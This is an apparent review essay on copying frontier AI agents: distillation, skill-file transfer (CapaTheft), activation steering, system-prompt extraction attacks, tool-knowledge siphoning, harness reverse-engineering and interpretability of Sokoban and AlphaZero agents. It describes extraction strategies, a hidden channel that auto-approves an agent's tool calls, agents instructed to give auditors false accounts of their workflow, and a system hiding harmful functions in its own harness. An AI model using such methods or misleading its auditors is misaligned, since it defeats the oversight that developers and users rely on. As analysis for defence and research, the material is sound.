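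Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that these figures come from Anthropic's own measurements and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers, including legitimate ones, for some blocked requests, even when Claude produced no response.

In November, OpenAI published results from tests in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning. When the model had produced the reasoning for an earlier prompt, the attackers succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning produced in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

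A reduction of this size helps more against distillation than against password theft, because distillation needs many traces while a password thief needs only one success. If the rates applied to each request separately, 16,000 requests would yield about 8,600 traces at 54% and about 32 at 0.2%, which would be of little use for training a large model.

These figures all concern hidden reasoning, but the February campaigns mainly targeted coding and tool use, much of which appears in the visible record. In OpenAI's experiment, a student model trained on visible material could still do well. The defences therefore make distillation slower and more expensive but don't remove the main source of examples.

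### Copying an agent from one recording

Distillation on this scale changes the student's weights and needs many examples. CapaTheft, which Lyu and colleagues used to rewrite a weak agent's skills, leaves the agent's weights unchanged and needs fewer examples.

They started from the failure described earlier, in which a strong agent's skill files did little for a weak one. Write $C(A, K)$ for the success rate of agent $A$ with skill files $K$. The "skill execution gap" is the difference that remains when both agents have the strong agent's files:

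$$C(A_{\text{strong}}, K) - C(A_{\text{weak}}, K) = 80.44 - 30.64 = 49.8 \text{ points}.$$

The weak agent's pass rate was 21.13% without skill files, and the strong agent's complete written procedures raised it by less than ten percentage points.

One of the tasks shows what a skill file can leave out. The agent had to measure how closely two economic series move together, and the file listed the steps: clean the data, correct for inflation, remove the long-term trend and calculate the correlation. It didn't mention that the quarterly data tables printed the year only beside the first quarter. The strong agent filled in the missing years and checked that the series lined up. The weak agent misaligned the series, so it did every later step on the wrong numbers.

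CapaTheft finds such omissions by comparing the weak agent's failures with one successful recording of the strong agent. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol by default, first turns the recording into a general outline of stages and checks. After the weak agent attempts the same task several times, the third model looks for the mistakes that caused its failures. It has to ignore harmless differences, since two agents can take different routes to a correct result. It then adds explicit instructions to the skill files, and the weak agent tries again. In the economics task, the new instructions were to copy the year down the column, confirm that each year had four quarters, and check the alignment before going on.

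The team tested all eight pairings of four strong agents with two weak ones. With the rewritten skills, the weak agents passed between 70.77% and 83.72% of the test tasks. The weak agent that had passed 30.64% reached 72.80% when it learned from the same strong agent. In five of the eight pairings, the weak agent passed more tasks than the strong agent it learned from. Explicit checks probably explain some of that, because they leave less to the agent's judgment.

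The strong agent's recording accounted for somewhat less than half of the total gain on five hard task families. The weak agent passed 7.01% of the tasks without skills, 43.28% after the skills were rewritten using only its own failures, and 71.27% once the recording was added. The rest of the gain came from the initial skill files, the weak agent's practice and the third model's diagnosis. The third model could not have done the work alone, since it passed only 28.29% of these tasks without skills.

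For each task family, the copying took one query to the strong agent, about an hour, and $6.32 in fees for the third model. The rewritten skills also worked in a different harness and with a different weak model, without further changes.

### Why the result is narrower than it looks

The test covered 600 tasks, 30 from each of 20 task families. But the researchers chose families on which the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed with the same skills. An average sample of work would also include tasks that both agents can already do and tasks that the weak agent couldn't do with any instructions.

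The 600 tasks are also less varied than they may seem. Each family began with one original task, and a language model wrote the other 29 by changing details such as the numbers, names and input files while keeping the procedure the same. The weak agent learned from the original and was tested on the variations. An agent that has learned to fill in missing years should be able to do so in a new table of the same kind, but the test doesn't show whether it would notice a different gap in a different kind of table. The strong agent might well notice such a gap unprompted.

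CapaTheft is therefore good evidence that recordings can transfer a procedure, including steps nobody wrote down, but weak evidence about whether they can transfer whatever allowed the strong agent to work out those steps.

CapaTheft is hard to stop. Removing intermediate details from the recordings, the most effective of the four defences tested, lowered the weak agent's pass rate from 79.07% to 68.21% on five families. Anthropic's detectors look for huge numbers of similar prompts, but CapaTheft needs only one successful run per family, so a provider would have trouble distinguishing it from ordinary customer use.

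### Turning recordings into a steering direction

Researchers can also use a recording to change a copy's activations. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *REVEAL* with steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

They had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each task four times and kept recordings from tasks where it had both succeeded and failed. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, this left 124 recordings from 33 tasks. An open model then read the recordings as though it had written them. At each of the agent's responses, the researchers noted the open model's activations just before the response, at its first word and at its end. They summarised the change as

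$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_{\text{first}} + h_{\text{last}}\right) - h_{\text{before}}.$$

Next, they paired similar moments from successful and failed runs, subtracted one $r$ from the other, and averaged the differences. They scaled the average to length 1 to get the steering direction $v$. When the open model works on a task itself, the software adds $0.5v$ to the model's activations at one layer before each response.

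Suppose each list of activations has only two numbers, and a successful run has $(1, 0)$ before the response, $(2, 1)$ at the first word and $(2, 3)$ at the end. The average of the last two is $(2, 2)$, and subtracting $(1, 0)$ gives $r = (1, 2)$. If the matching moment in a failed run has $r = (1, 0)$, the difference is $(0, 2)$ and the direction is $(0, 1)$. Steering then adds 0.5 to only the second number before every response.

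All three open models improved on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Unchanged | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.71% | 39.33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.22% | 25.84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.37% | 10.11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 54.49%, so steering closed about a quarter of the gap for Qwen. Steering also cut the number of tokens Qwen read per task from 595,000 to about 144,000, and Qwen made far fewer tool calls. Ordinary distillation on the same 124 recordings scored lower, at 35.96%.

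The gains amount to five or six extra tasks per model. With 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about five percentage points, so chance could explain much of any single improvement, though it is less likely to explain all three. A larger concern is that Du and colleagues tested the method on the same set of tasks that the recordings came from, and they acknowledge that they didn't test it on new ones.

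REVEAL did not recover anything from inside GPT-5.6 Sol, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise by referring to reverse engineering "agentic latents". The paper's description of the method makes clear that every activation measured came from the open model as it read text. If two frontier models with completely different internals had written the same recordings word for word, REVEAL would produce the same steering direction for both.

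The researchers also found that different open models showed similar patterns when they read the same recordings. On Terminal-Bench, one measure of how activations changed from step to step correlated across models at 0.68 to 0.95. The shared text may be enough to explain this similarity. GPT-5.6 Sol might show the same patterns, but checking would require access to its activations.

### What a behavioural copy leaves out

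Safeguards are the most obvious thing a distilled model may lack. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep them but reports no test, though there are good reasons to expect this. Distillation doesn't copy the filters in the provider's service, and neither does stealing the weights. Stolen weights would include trained refusals, but a distilled model may lack those too, because someone collecting examples of successful work has good reason to discard refusals.

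OpenAI warns that a student model trained on harmless records, such as ordinary coding and defensive security work, may learn skills that also help with attacks. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of extracting cyber capabilities from American models to develop GLM-5.3. The Tribune reports that a US evaluation centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

Rare behaviour is likely to go missing for statistical reasons. If a model does something once in every million exchanges, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ exchanges is

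$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^n.$$

A campaign the size of DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges, would have about a 14% chance of capturing the behaviour at least once. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would contain about 13 examples, which would have little influence on training. Both estimates hold only if the behaviour turns up at random. If it depends on a situation that the distiller never creates, such as the model having control of a bank's payment system, no number of ordinary coding tasks will reveal it.

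Aims are harder still to copy reliably, because different aims, such as getting invoices right and passing tests, can lead to the same records. Training scores the student's tokens, not the purpose behind them, so the student may end up with the teacher's aim, another that fits the records, or one from its earlier training. It may also pick up tendencies that nobody meant to copy, since it learns from every token. A safety evaluation of the original therefore doesn't show that the copy is safe, and examining the copy's activations would not establish what the original was trying to do.

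Some of the teacher's abilities are beyond the student. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power is available for training. In REVEAL, distillation on Sol's recordings raised Qwen's score on the 55 medium tasks from 24 to 27. On the 30 hard tasks, of which Sol solved 39%, Qwen's score fell from three to two. These numbers are small, but the student seems to have improved mainly on tasks at which it was already fairly capable.

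### Copying an AGI-scale system

At CapaTheft's prices, the third model's fees for 10,000 task families would be about $63,000. This estimate is extrapolated from 20 families and assumes that every task has an automatic check and consists of steps the weak agent can already carry out. Those assumptions exclude much of what would make a system AGI-scale, such as choosing what to work on or solving a problem for which no procedure exists. For example, a recording of a mathematical discovery shows how to repeat that discovery, but not necessarily how to make a new one.

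Long tasks would also magnify small differences between the original and the copy. In the pair of agents discussed above, the original passed 80.44% of tasks and the copy 72.80%. If a project required ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to repair a failure, the original would complete it about 11% of the time and the copy about 4%. Agents that can detect and correct their own mistakes would do better, but the weak agents lacked error recovery, among other abilities.

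Recordings of an AGI-scale system's work probably would not be enough to copy it fully, unless the model trained on them was already close to that level. A rival laboratory with its own frontier model might have one that close, and it would gain the most from good examples.

A partial copy could still be catastrophic. An attacker who wants to disable a power grid may need only one procedure, and CapaTheft transferred single procedures well. The researchers tested it on harmless office, engineering and science tasks, so how well it would work on dangerous ones is unknown. If it did work, the provider's safeguards could protect the public only by preventing the original system from producing even one successful recording of such a task.

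## Recovering the instructions and tools around a model

CapaTheft uses observations of a strong agent at work to improve a weak one. Outsiders can also try to recover the strong agent's harness and tools. Outsiders have recovered harnesses and tools more completely than any other part of an agent because these consist of readable text and code.

### Why hidden instructions leak

A system prompt is the block of instructions a developer places before a user's request. The model has to read these instructions to follow them, and it receives them in the same stream of tokens as everything else. Labels mark which text came from the developer and which from the user, but nothing in the model's design enforces the distinction. The model learns to give the developer's text priority only through training, and when that training fails, it can repeat, translate or describe its instructions for anyone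 who finds the right way to ask.

In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave each of 363 models a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into revealing it, and succeeded with 296. The codes were impossible to guess, so every success was a real leak. But a single leak was enough to count as a success, and a model might be less likely to reveal a real password than a meaningless code. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, advises developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

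### Judging a recovery without the original

An outsider who extracts a real system prompt usually has nothing to compare it with, whereas a planted code is easy to check. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Just Ask* when they tried to extract the prompts of 41 models in January 2026. They describe all 41 as commercial, but only 12 were closed. The rest were open-weight models or community variants.

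Their system, JustAsk, is a coding agent with a fixed list of 28 conversational strategies. Half of these use a single message and half use several. Some disguise the request as another kind of task, while others rely on persuasion, such as starting with a small request and building up. JustAsk chooses the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}},$$

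where $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times JustAsk has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies that it has rarely tried. Suppose one strategy has worked in three of six attempts and another has failed twice. Their values are 1.33 and 1.44, so JustAsk gives the failed strategy another chance.

JustAsk judged whether an answer was genuine by asking again, in the same way and in different ways, and comparing the answers. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. An average similarity of 0.7 or more counted as a success, and all 41 models passed. Only 46% would have passed at a threshold of 0.85.

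This test is imperfect because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one. A model called directly through an API may also have few or no hidden instructions, and might then describe habits from its training instead. The researchers graded 28 of the recoveries as containing little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm, 12 as containing specific rules, and only one, from xAI's Grok, as reproducing the actual text.

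JustAsk did well in some cases where the true text was available. Its version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revealed its own instructions on request and then got its four subagents to reveal theirs, for a total of 6,973 tokens. One subagent's recovered prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the text that other analysts had extracted from the program itself. Two open-source coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, scored 0.87 and 0.67. JustAsk can clearly recover real instructions from some agents, but its 100% success rate is better evidence that models describe themselves consistently than that all 41 models leaked a prompt.

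### Longer prompts are harder to recover

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, sorted 150 system prompts into five levels of complexity. The simplest described a persona in about 100 tokens. The most complex came from real products, covered tools, procedures and safety rules, and could exceed 4,000 tokens. A standard attack on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and also did worse when the service showed only the final answer.

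Li and colleagues found that common measures of similarity can be badly misleading. In one example, the true prompt told an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that told the agent to refuse both tasks scored 97 out of 100 on a measure meant to capture meaning, while a correct paraphrase in a different format scored 87. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the prompt's key terms, such as tool names and constraints, appeared in the recovered version. JustAsk used a different measure of similarity, which could miss similar errors.

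Their own attack, ExtraHerO, rebuilds a prompt section by section and uses the gaps in each draft to choose the next question. Its recovered prompts were 75% similar to the originals on average but contained only 31% of the key terms. In tests on six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers, similarity ranged from 78% to 87%, and the share of key terms ranged from 4% to 77%. An outsider could learn roughly what these agents' instructions were about but would usually miss most of the details.

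The choice of measure also affects how well defences seem to work. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced similarity by only 6%. When Li and colleagues added such an instruction, similarity fell from 81% to 73%, but the share of key terms fell from 50% to 15%. The instruction may protect details better than JustAsk's results suggest, although Li and colleagues made no special effort to get around it with ExtraHerO.

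Long prompts can still leak. Li and colleagues took some of the prompts for their hardest level from public collections of leaked prompts, so other people had already extracted them. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) used a leaked Claude prompt of 252,127 characters, or roughly 60,000 tokens, and checked it against material Anthropic had published. An automated attack with limited queries may struggle with a prompt of that size, but thousands of curious users can keep trying and compare their results.

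### Harnesses that change with each task

Some agents decide for each task which subagents to launch and how to divide the work, so no fixed text describes the whole procedure. In *Agent Harness Distillation*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three such systems to carry out tasks and then describe how they had done them. On average, 83% of the details in the descriptions matched the system's logs for that run, but only 48% matched a run of the same task in which the system wasn't asked for a description.

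The researchers split the total error into two parts:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_A + \epsilon_E.$$

Here $\epsilon_E$ is the error in the agent's account of the run, and $\epsilon_A$ is the change that the request makes to the run. The request encouraged agents to launch subagents and check facts, so it probably caused some of the behaviour they described. A more accurate account would reduce $\epsilon_E$ but not $\epsilon_A$.

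Cui and colleagues then built and refined new harnesses from these descriptions. Using the same models, the copies performed within 2.2% of the originals, but their structure was only 54% similar. As with the last layer of a language model, an outsider can't tell which version is the original.

A developer can also instruct an agent to invent a false account of its workflow. This cut the share of accurate details from 83% to 48% without reducing the agents' accuracy on their tasks. This defence would be awkward for an AGI-scale system, because a safety auditor who questioned the system could get the same false account as a thief.

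### Rebuilding the content behind an agent's tools

A harness also connects the model to information. Suppose the shop with the faulty invoices runs another agent that answers customers' questions by searching a private file of product tests. Customers can't open the file, but each answer reveals a little of it. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ToolSiphon to see how much of such a source an outsider could reconstruct.

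The agent might search the wrong source, or shorten a detailed question to one keyword that keeps returning the same records. To reach the right source, ToolSiphon compares the tools' descriptions and asks about what only the target tool offers. To avoid getting the same records again, it uses names and other specific facts from earlier answers in later questions, since an agent is more likely to keep these details when it writes a search.

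The main tests used sources of 200 records and allowed 200 queries. ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average with rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them. The best earlier method, adapted for this task, recovered 47% with the same descriptions. Ordinary use also reveals records. On a medical source, 200 expert-level exam questions recovered 41% of the records, compared with ToolSiphon's 82%.

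ToolSiphon had a generous allowance of one query per record. It recovered a smaller share when the researchers enlarged the sources to 700 and then 1,000 records without allowing more queries. It also can't reach records the user isn't permitted to see. Permissions are a firmer defence than instructions, since telling the agent to reject extraction attempts only lowered recovery on the medical source from 82% to 58%. But 56% of the 4,626 tools that Zang and colleagues examined had no permission checks of their own.

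### Taking the software apart

When a harness runs on the user's computer, an analyst can use standard tools to recover much of how it works, without having to persuade the model to reveal anything. A decompiler, for instance, turns a compiled program back into something close to readable code.

Todd Manning presented an analysis of Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Claude Cowork at the RECON security conference in June 2026. Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general computer work, runs Claude Code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what the agent can reach. Manning recovered the virtual machine's full hardware configuration and the protocol it uses to communicate with the user's real computer (Recon, *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, 2026). He also found a hidden Bluetooth link to a companion device that could automatically approve every tool request the model made.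 AI agents helped with the analysis, which confirmed security flaws in several components.

Sometimes a developer publishes the code by accident. In March 2026, a release of Claude Code included a file that exposed more than 500,000 lines of its source code (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code*, Anthropic confirmed the leak and attributed it to a mishap, not a malicious insider. Programmers soon rebuilt the harness's architecture in two other programming languages.

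*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) used the leaked code to examine Claude Code alongside ten other harnesses. The paper counted 43 tools, and the code showed the exact rules for running them. For example, Claude Code can search several files at once but makes edits one at a time. Reading the code establishes such a rule more reliably than any conversation with the agent would.

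### What a recovered harness explains

The parts of a harness differ in how firmly they control an agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) as a boundary that the operating system enforces. Someone who recovers all three learns what the agent can't do and what its developer wants it to do. The agent's choice among the actions it can still take depends mostly on the model.

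In the invoice example, the harness might show that the agent must ask before deleting files and should run the tests before finishing. It wouldn't show how the model recognised the faulty 1, or whether the model would tamper with the tests if it couldn't find a proper fix.

A large harness also doesn't seem to account for most of an agent's ability. Barbaste and colleagues cite a score of at least 74% for Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Claude Code scored 72.7%. The developers reported these scores themselves and used different models, so the comparison is rough. But Kimi K3 scored nearly the same in two harnesses, which supports the same conclusion. Much of the extra code in the larger products handles safety, recovery from errors and convenience.

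An attacker may not need to know how the model decides. Li and colleagues tested whether recovered prompts helped them hijack a chatbot. The success rate rose from 13% to 77% with the prompts ExtraHerO recovered, but it also rose to 41% with those from another method, which contained less than 1% of the key terms. The researchers worded the hijacking attempts differently when they included a recovered prompt, which probably explains part of the increase.

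Knowledge of the controls could be more dangerous than knowledge of the prompt. If an AGI-scale system managed a power grid, an attacker who found a hidden way to approve its actions automatically could remove the human check without understanding the model's weights. Defenders would need to find it first, and the same kind of software analysis could help them.

### Agents that write their own harnesses

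Agents already write parts of the software and instructions they run on. Barbaste and colleagues describe Hermes, an open-source agent that writes and improves its own skill files, and Codex, which keeps its own notes across sessions. Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* reports that a team built Claude Cowork in about a week and a half by directing several copies of Claude Code.

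Other researchers have automated the design of the harness. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a harness started with a single command-line tool and evolved until it scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from new tools, memory and control software, not from changes to the system prompt alone. Extracting only the prompt from such an agent would miss most of what improved it.

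If this continues, a harness will become more valuable to recover, because it will contain procedures that the agent worked out after training and that aren't in its weights. But a copy will also go out of date faster. Outsiders may also find it harder to obtain one. Codex now encrypts the tasks its main agent sends to subagents, and Google has moved consumers from the open-source Gemini CLI to a closed successor.

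The developers of an AGI-scale system might have trouble understanding its harness even with full access. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about ten months of full-time work to read as much code as the Claude Code leak exposed. If the system rewrote its tools every week, no human reader could keep up, and a system with harmful aims could hide a dangerous function among thousands of useful ones. Developers could still limit the damage with permissions that the system could not edit, if those permissions were short enough for people to check.

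## Decoding plans and concepts in game-playing agents

The model chooses what to do within the limits a harness sets. So far, researchers have explained such choices best in agents that play games. With full access to the weights, they found where one small agent stores its plan, watched the plan form, and changed it to make the agent act differently. They also extracted ideas that seem to be missing from human games from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught some of them to grandmasters.

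### A small network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a warehouse. The player moves one square at a time and can push boxes but not pull them. A single bad push, such as one into the wrong corner, can make the level impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. The standard training levels are 10-by-10 grids with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets.

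In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 of these levels. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box put on a target, minus 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave the network the rules or a planning method. It has 1.29 million weights, and Kimi K3 has about two million times as many.

The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. This layout greatly helped researchers study the network.

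### Where the network stores its plan

The first studies used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's activations. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which way a box would next be pushed off each square. The probe predicted more than 90% of the box moves that were 50 steps away. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues found similar plans in a network of the same design that they had trained separately.

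Later, it emerged that nobody needed a probe to see the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many of them simply display it. Suppose a box in the top left corner of a small room has to reach the bottom right, and the network intends to push it down twice and then right twice. In an idealised version, the "down" and "right" channels would hold

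$$\text{down} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{right} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A high number means a box on that square will go in that channel's direction. The real network has several channels per direction, some covering roughly the next 10 steps and others covering steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions at different times.

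The researchers counted 59 channels that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

### How the plan grows and corrects itself

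The plan starts as a few active squares beside the boxes and targets. It is then extended by kernels, small blocks of weights that calculate each square's new value from the values around it. Some extend a route forwards from a box, and others extend one backwards from a target. When the two meet, they form a complete route.

A simplified row of squares shows how this works. Suppose a box is on the first square, and in each round a square receives 0.8 times the value of its left-hand neighbour. After three rounds the "right" channel reads

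$$1, \quad 0.8, \quad 0.64, \quad 0.512.$$

The kernels that extend a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so a route normally runs straight until something blocks it.

Walls produce negative values. The same kernels that extend a route also pass these negative values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative develop. The 2025 team tested this on a level where the network first planned a route into a dead end and then backed out. When they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. In a larger test, the same change prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but in only 49% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

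If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split, and only the stronger one stays active. Removing the weights responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

This account also helped fix a failure. The original network could solve zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but not larger ones, because the plan faded before it reached the end. In the simplified row, the value ten squares from the box would be 0.11. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. In the simplified row, this would raise 0.8 to 0.96 and the tenth value to 0.66. Multiplying by 1.4 instead would raise 0.8 to 1.12, so the values would grow without limit. The real network's activations did become chaotic at that setting on one very large level.

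More time also improves the plan. Letting the network process the first position for six extra steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, and in Bush and colleagues' network the plan became steadily more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation. The first network also gained time by walking in a circle at the start of some levels without touching a box, even though this loses points. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and making it wait six steps first removed about 75% of the early ones. Someone who saw only the trajectory would probably have dismissed the circling as wasted movement.

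It was less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had looked for such values and found none. Bush and colleagues thought the network's planning strongly resembled a search from both ends at once. The later analysis of the weights found that competing routes exist side by side, which mostly supports Bush and colleagues. But the network picks the route with the stronger activation, and that activation isn't an estimate of the points the route will earn. This may be why Taufeeque and colleagues found no such estimate.

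### Changing the plan

If these activations are the plan, editing them should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built levels where the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to the start of the long route. In the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar strength did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

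The 2025 team edited the channels directly and counted how often the agent's next move changed as intended, over 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next move | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box plan, through the earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Player plan, through the earlier probe | 20.7% |

The first result is the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output. The box-movement result is more informative about planning. The low score for player movement can be explained by how it was tested. Those channels affect the outcome only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was.

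The earlier player probe predicted the player's movements reasonably well, but editing the activations it read rarely changed those movements. A probe can pick up activations that merely accompany the plan, so a successful prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### An aim that differs from the reward

The network's training reward subtracts points for every step, so the best plan is the shortest. The network usually takes the shortest route, so an observer would naturally conclude that it aims to save steps.

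Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn, it chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. They concluded that the network favours whichever valid route it can complete soonest. This is normally the shorter route, because it has fewer squares to draw.

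The difference is harmless in Sokoban and was demonstrated on a single specially built level. Still, as with the invoice agent's aims, a record of ordinary behaviour couldn't establish that the difference exists. The researchers consider the network a "mesa-optimizer", an AI that has learned to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. Such a goal may differ from the one its developers rewarded.

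### What stayed unexplained

Twenty-one of the 96 channels still had no label. The researchers could not explain when the agent leaves one box and starts on another. Sometimes moving the player one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape made the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

They describe their result as a partial reverse engineering, and I see no reason to call it more than that.

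The main mechanisms seem reliable, since four more networks trained from different random starting points developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. A different design, such as a transformer, might solve the same puzzles differently.

### Finding ideas that human games lack

The researchers studying Sokoban knew which concepts to look for, because people also think about which way to push a box. A stronger agent might use concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero is a good place to look for them, because it learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be predicted from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that people lack.

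AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that tries out possible continuations. In a given position, the search ends up with a preferred line of play and several weaker ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activations. If $z_t^+$ are the activations at move $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those of a weaker line, they looked for

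$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The expression $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$. Keeping this sum small sets most of the numbers to zero, which leaves a simpler concept.

Suppose the preferred line gives the activations $(3, 4)$, a weaker line gives $(1, 2)$, and $v$ must score the preferred line at least 1 higher, since otherwise a $v$ of all zeros would qualify. Then $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ work equally well, so the concept could lie in either number. If a second weaker line gives $(1, 4)$, only $(0.5, 0)$ still works at that size, so the concept must lie in the first number. For the same reason, the researchers compared each preferred line with several weaker ones that branched off at different moves.

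This procedure produces many candidate concepts, which the researchers narrowed down with two filters. One tested whether a concept was teachable. The researchers collected positions that illustrated the concept and used them to train another AI that didn't know it. They kept the concept if this second AI improved at similar positions, which a random direction should not cause.

The other filter tested whether a concept was new. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the ranks of the resulting activations, the same measure used to find the width of OpenAI's models. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games had the higher rank, so they contained patterns that no combination of the human patterns could reproduce. The filter kept only concepts that included information from these extra patterns.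 Such concepts are absent from the sampled human games, but a grandmaster might still know one and seldom get the chance to play it.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives an example in which White's queen and rooks are placed to attack the black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook to press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

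### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

Four of the world's top grandmasters took part in the final test. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total. Schut and colleagues counted how often the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move.

All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. The average rose from about a quarter to just under half.

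Each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest of these gains is one extra puzzle and the largest is five. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the combined improvement, but all four players received the lesson, so there was no control group. Some of the gain could have come from practice, easier puzzles in the second test, or the players noticing that AlphaZero's answers tended to be surprising. The test also didn't measure whether the grandmasters won more games.

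### Concepts that nobody has yet

Unfamiliar concepts are a serious obstacle to understanding a system more capable than its examiners. Someone must choose a concept and label examples of it before training a probe to detect it. An examiner who probes a superhuman system's activations for a list of human concepts could find all of them and still miss the concept behind the system's decision.

The AlphaZero study offers a partial answer, because its method starts from the system's own preferences and needs no human labels. The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study to researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on superhuman systems. The results support his argument only for concepts that form a straight direction in the activations, and the teachability filter had already discarded any concepts the AI student couldn't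 learn. The study therefore shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't estimate how many they can't learn.

People can also learn to use a concept without being able to state it. Schut and colleagues found their concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and described the one behind the queen's retreat only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board. A rough description is enough for a chess player, but someone deciding whether to let an AI system reorganise a power grid would need to know the purpose of the reorganisation.

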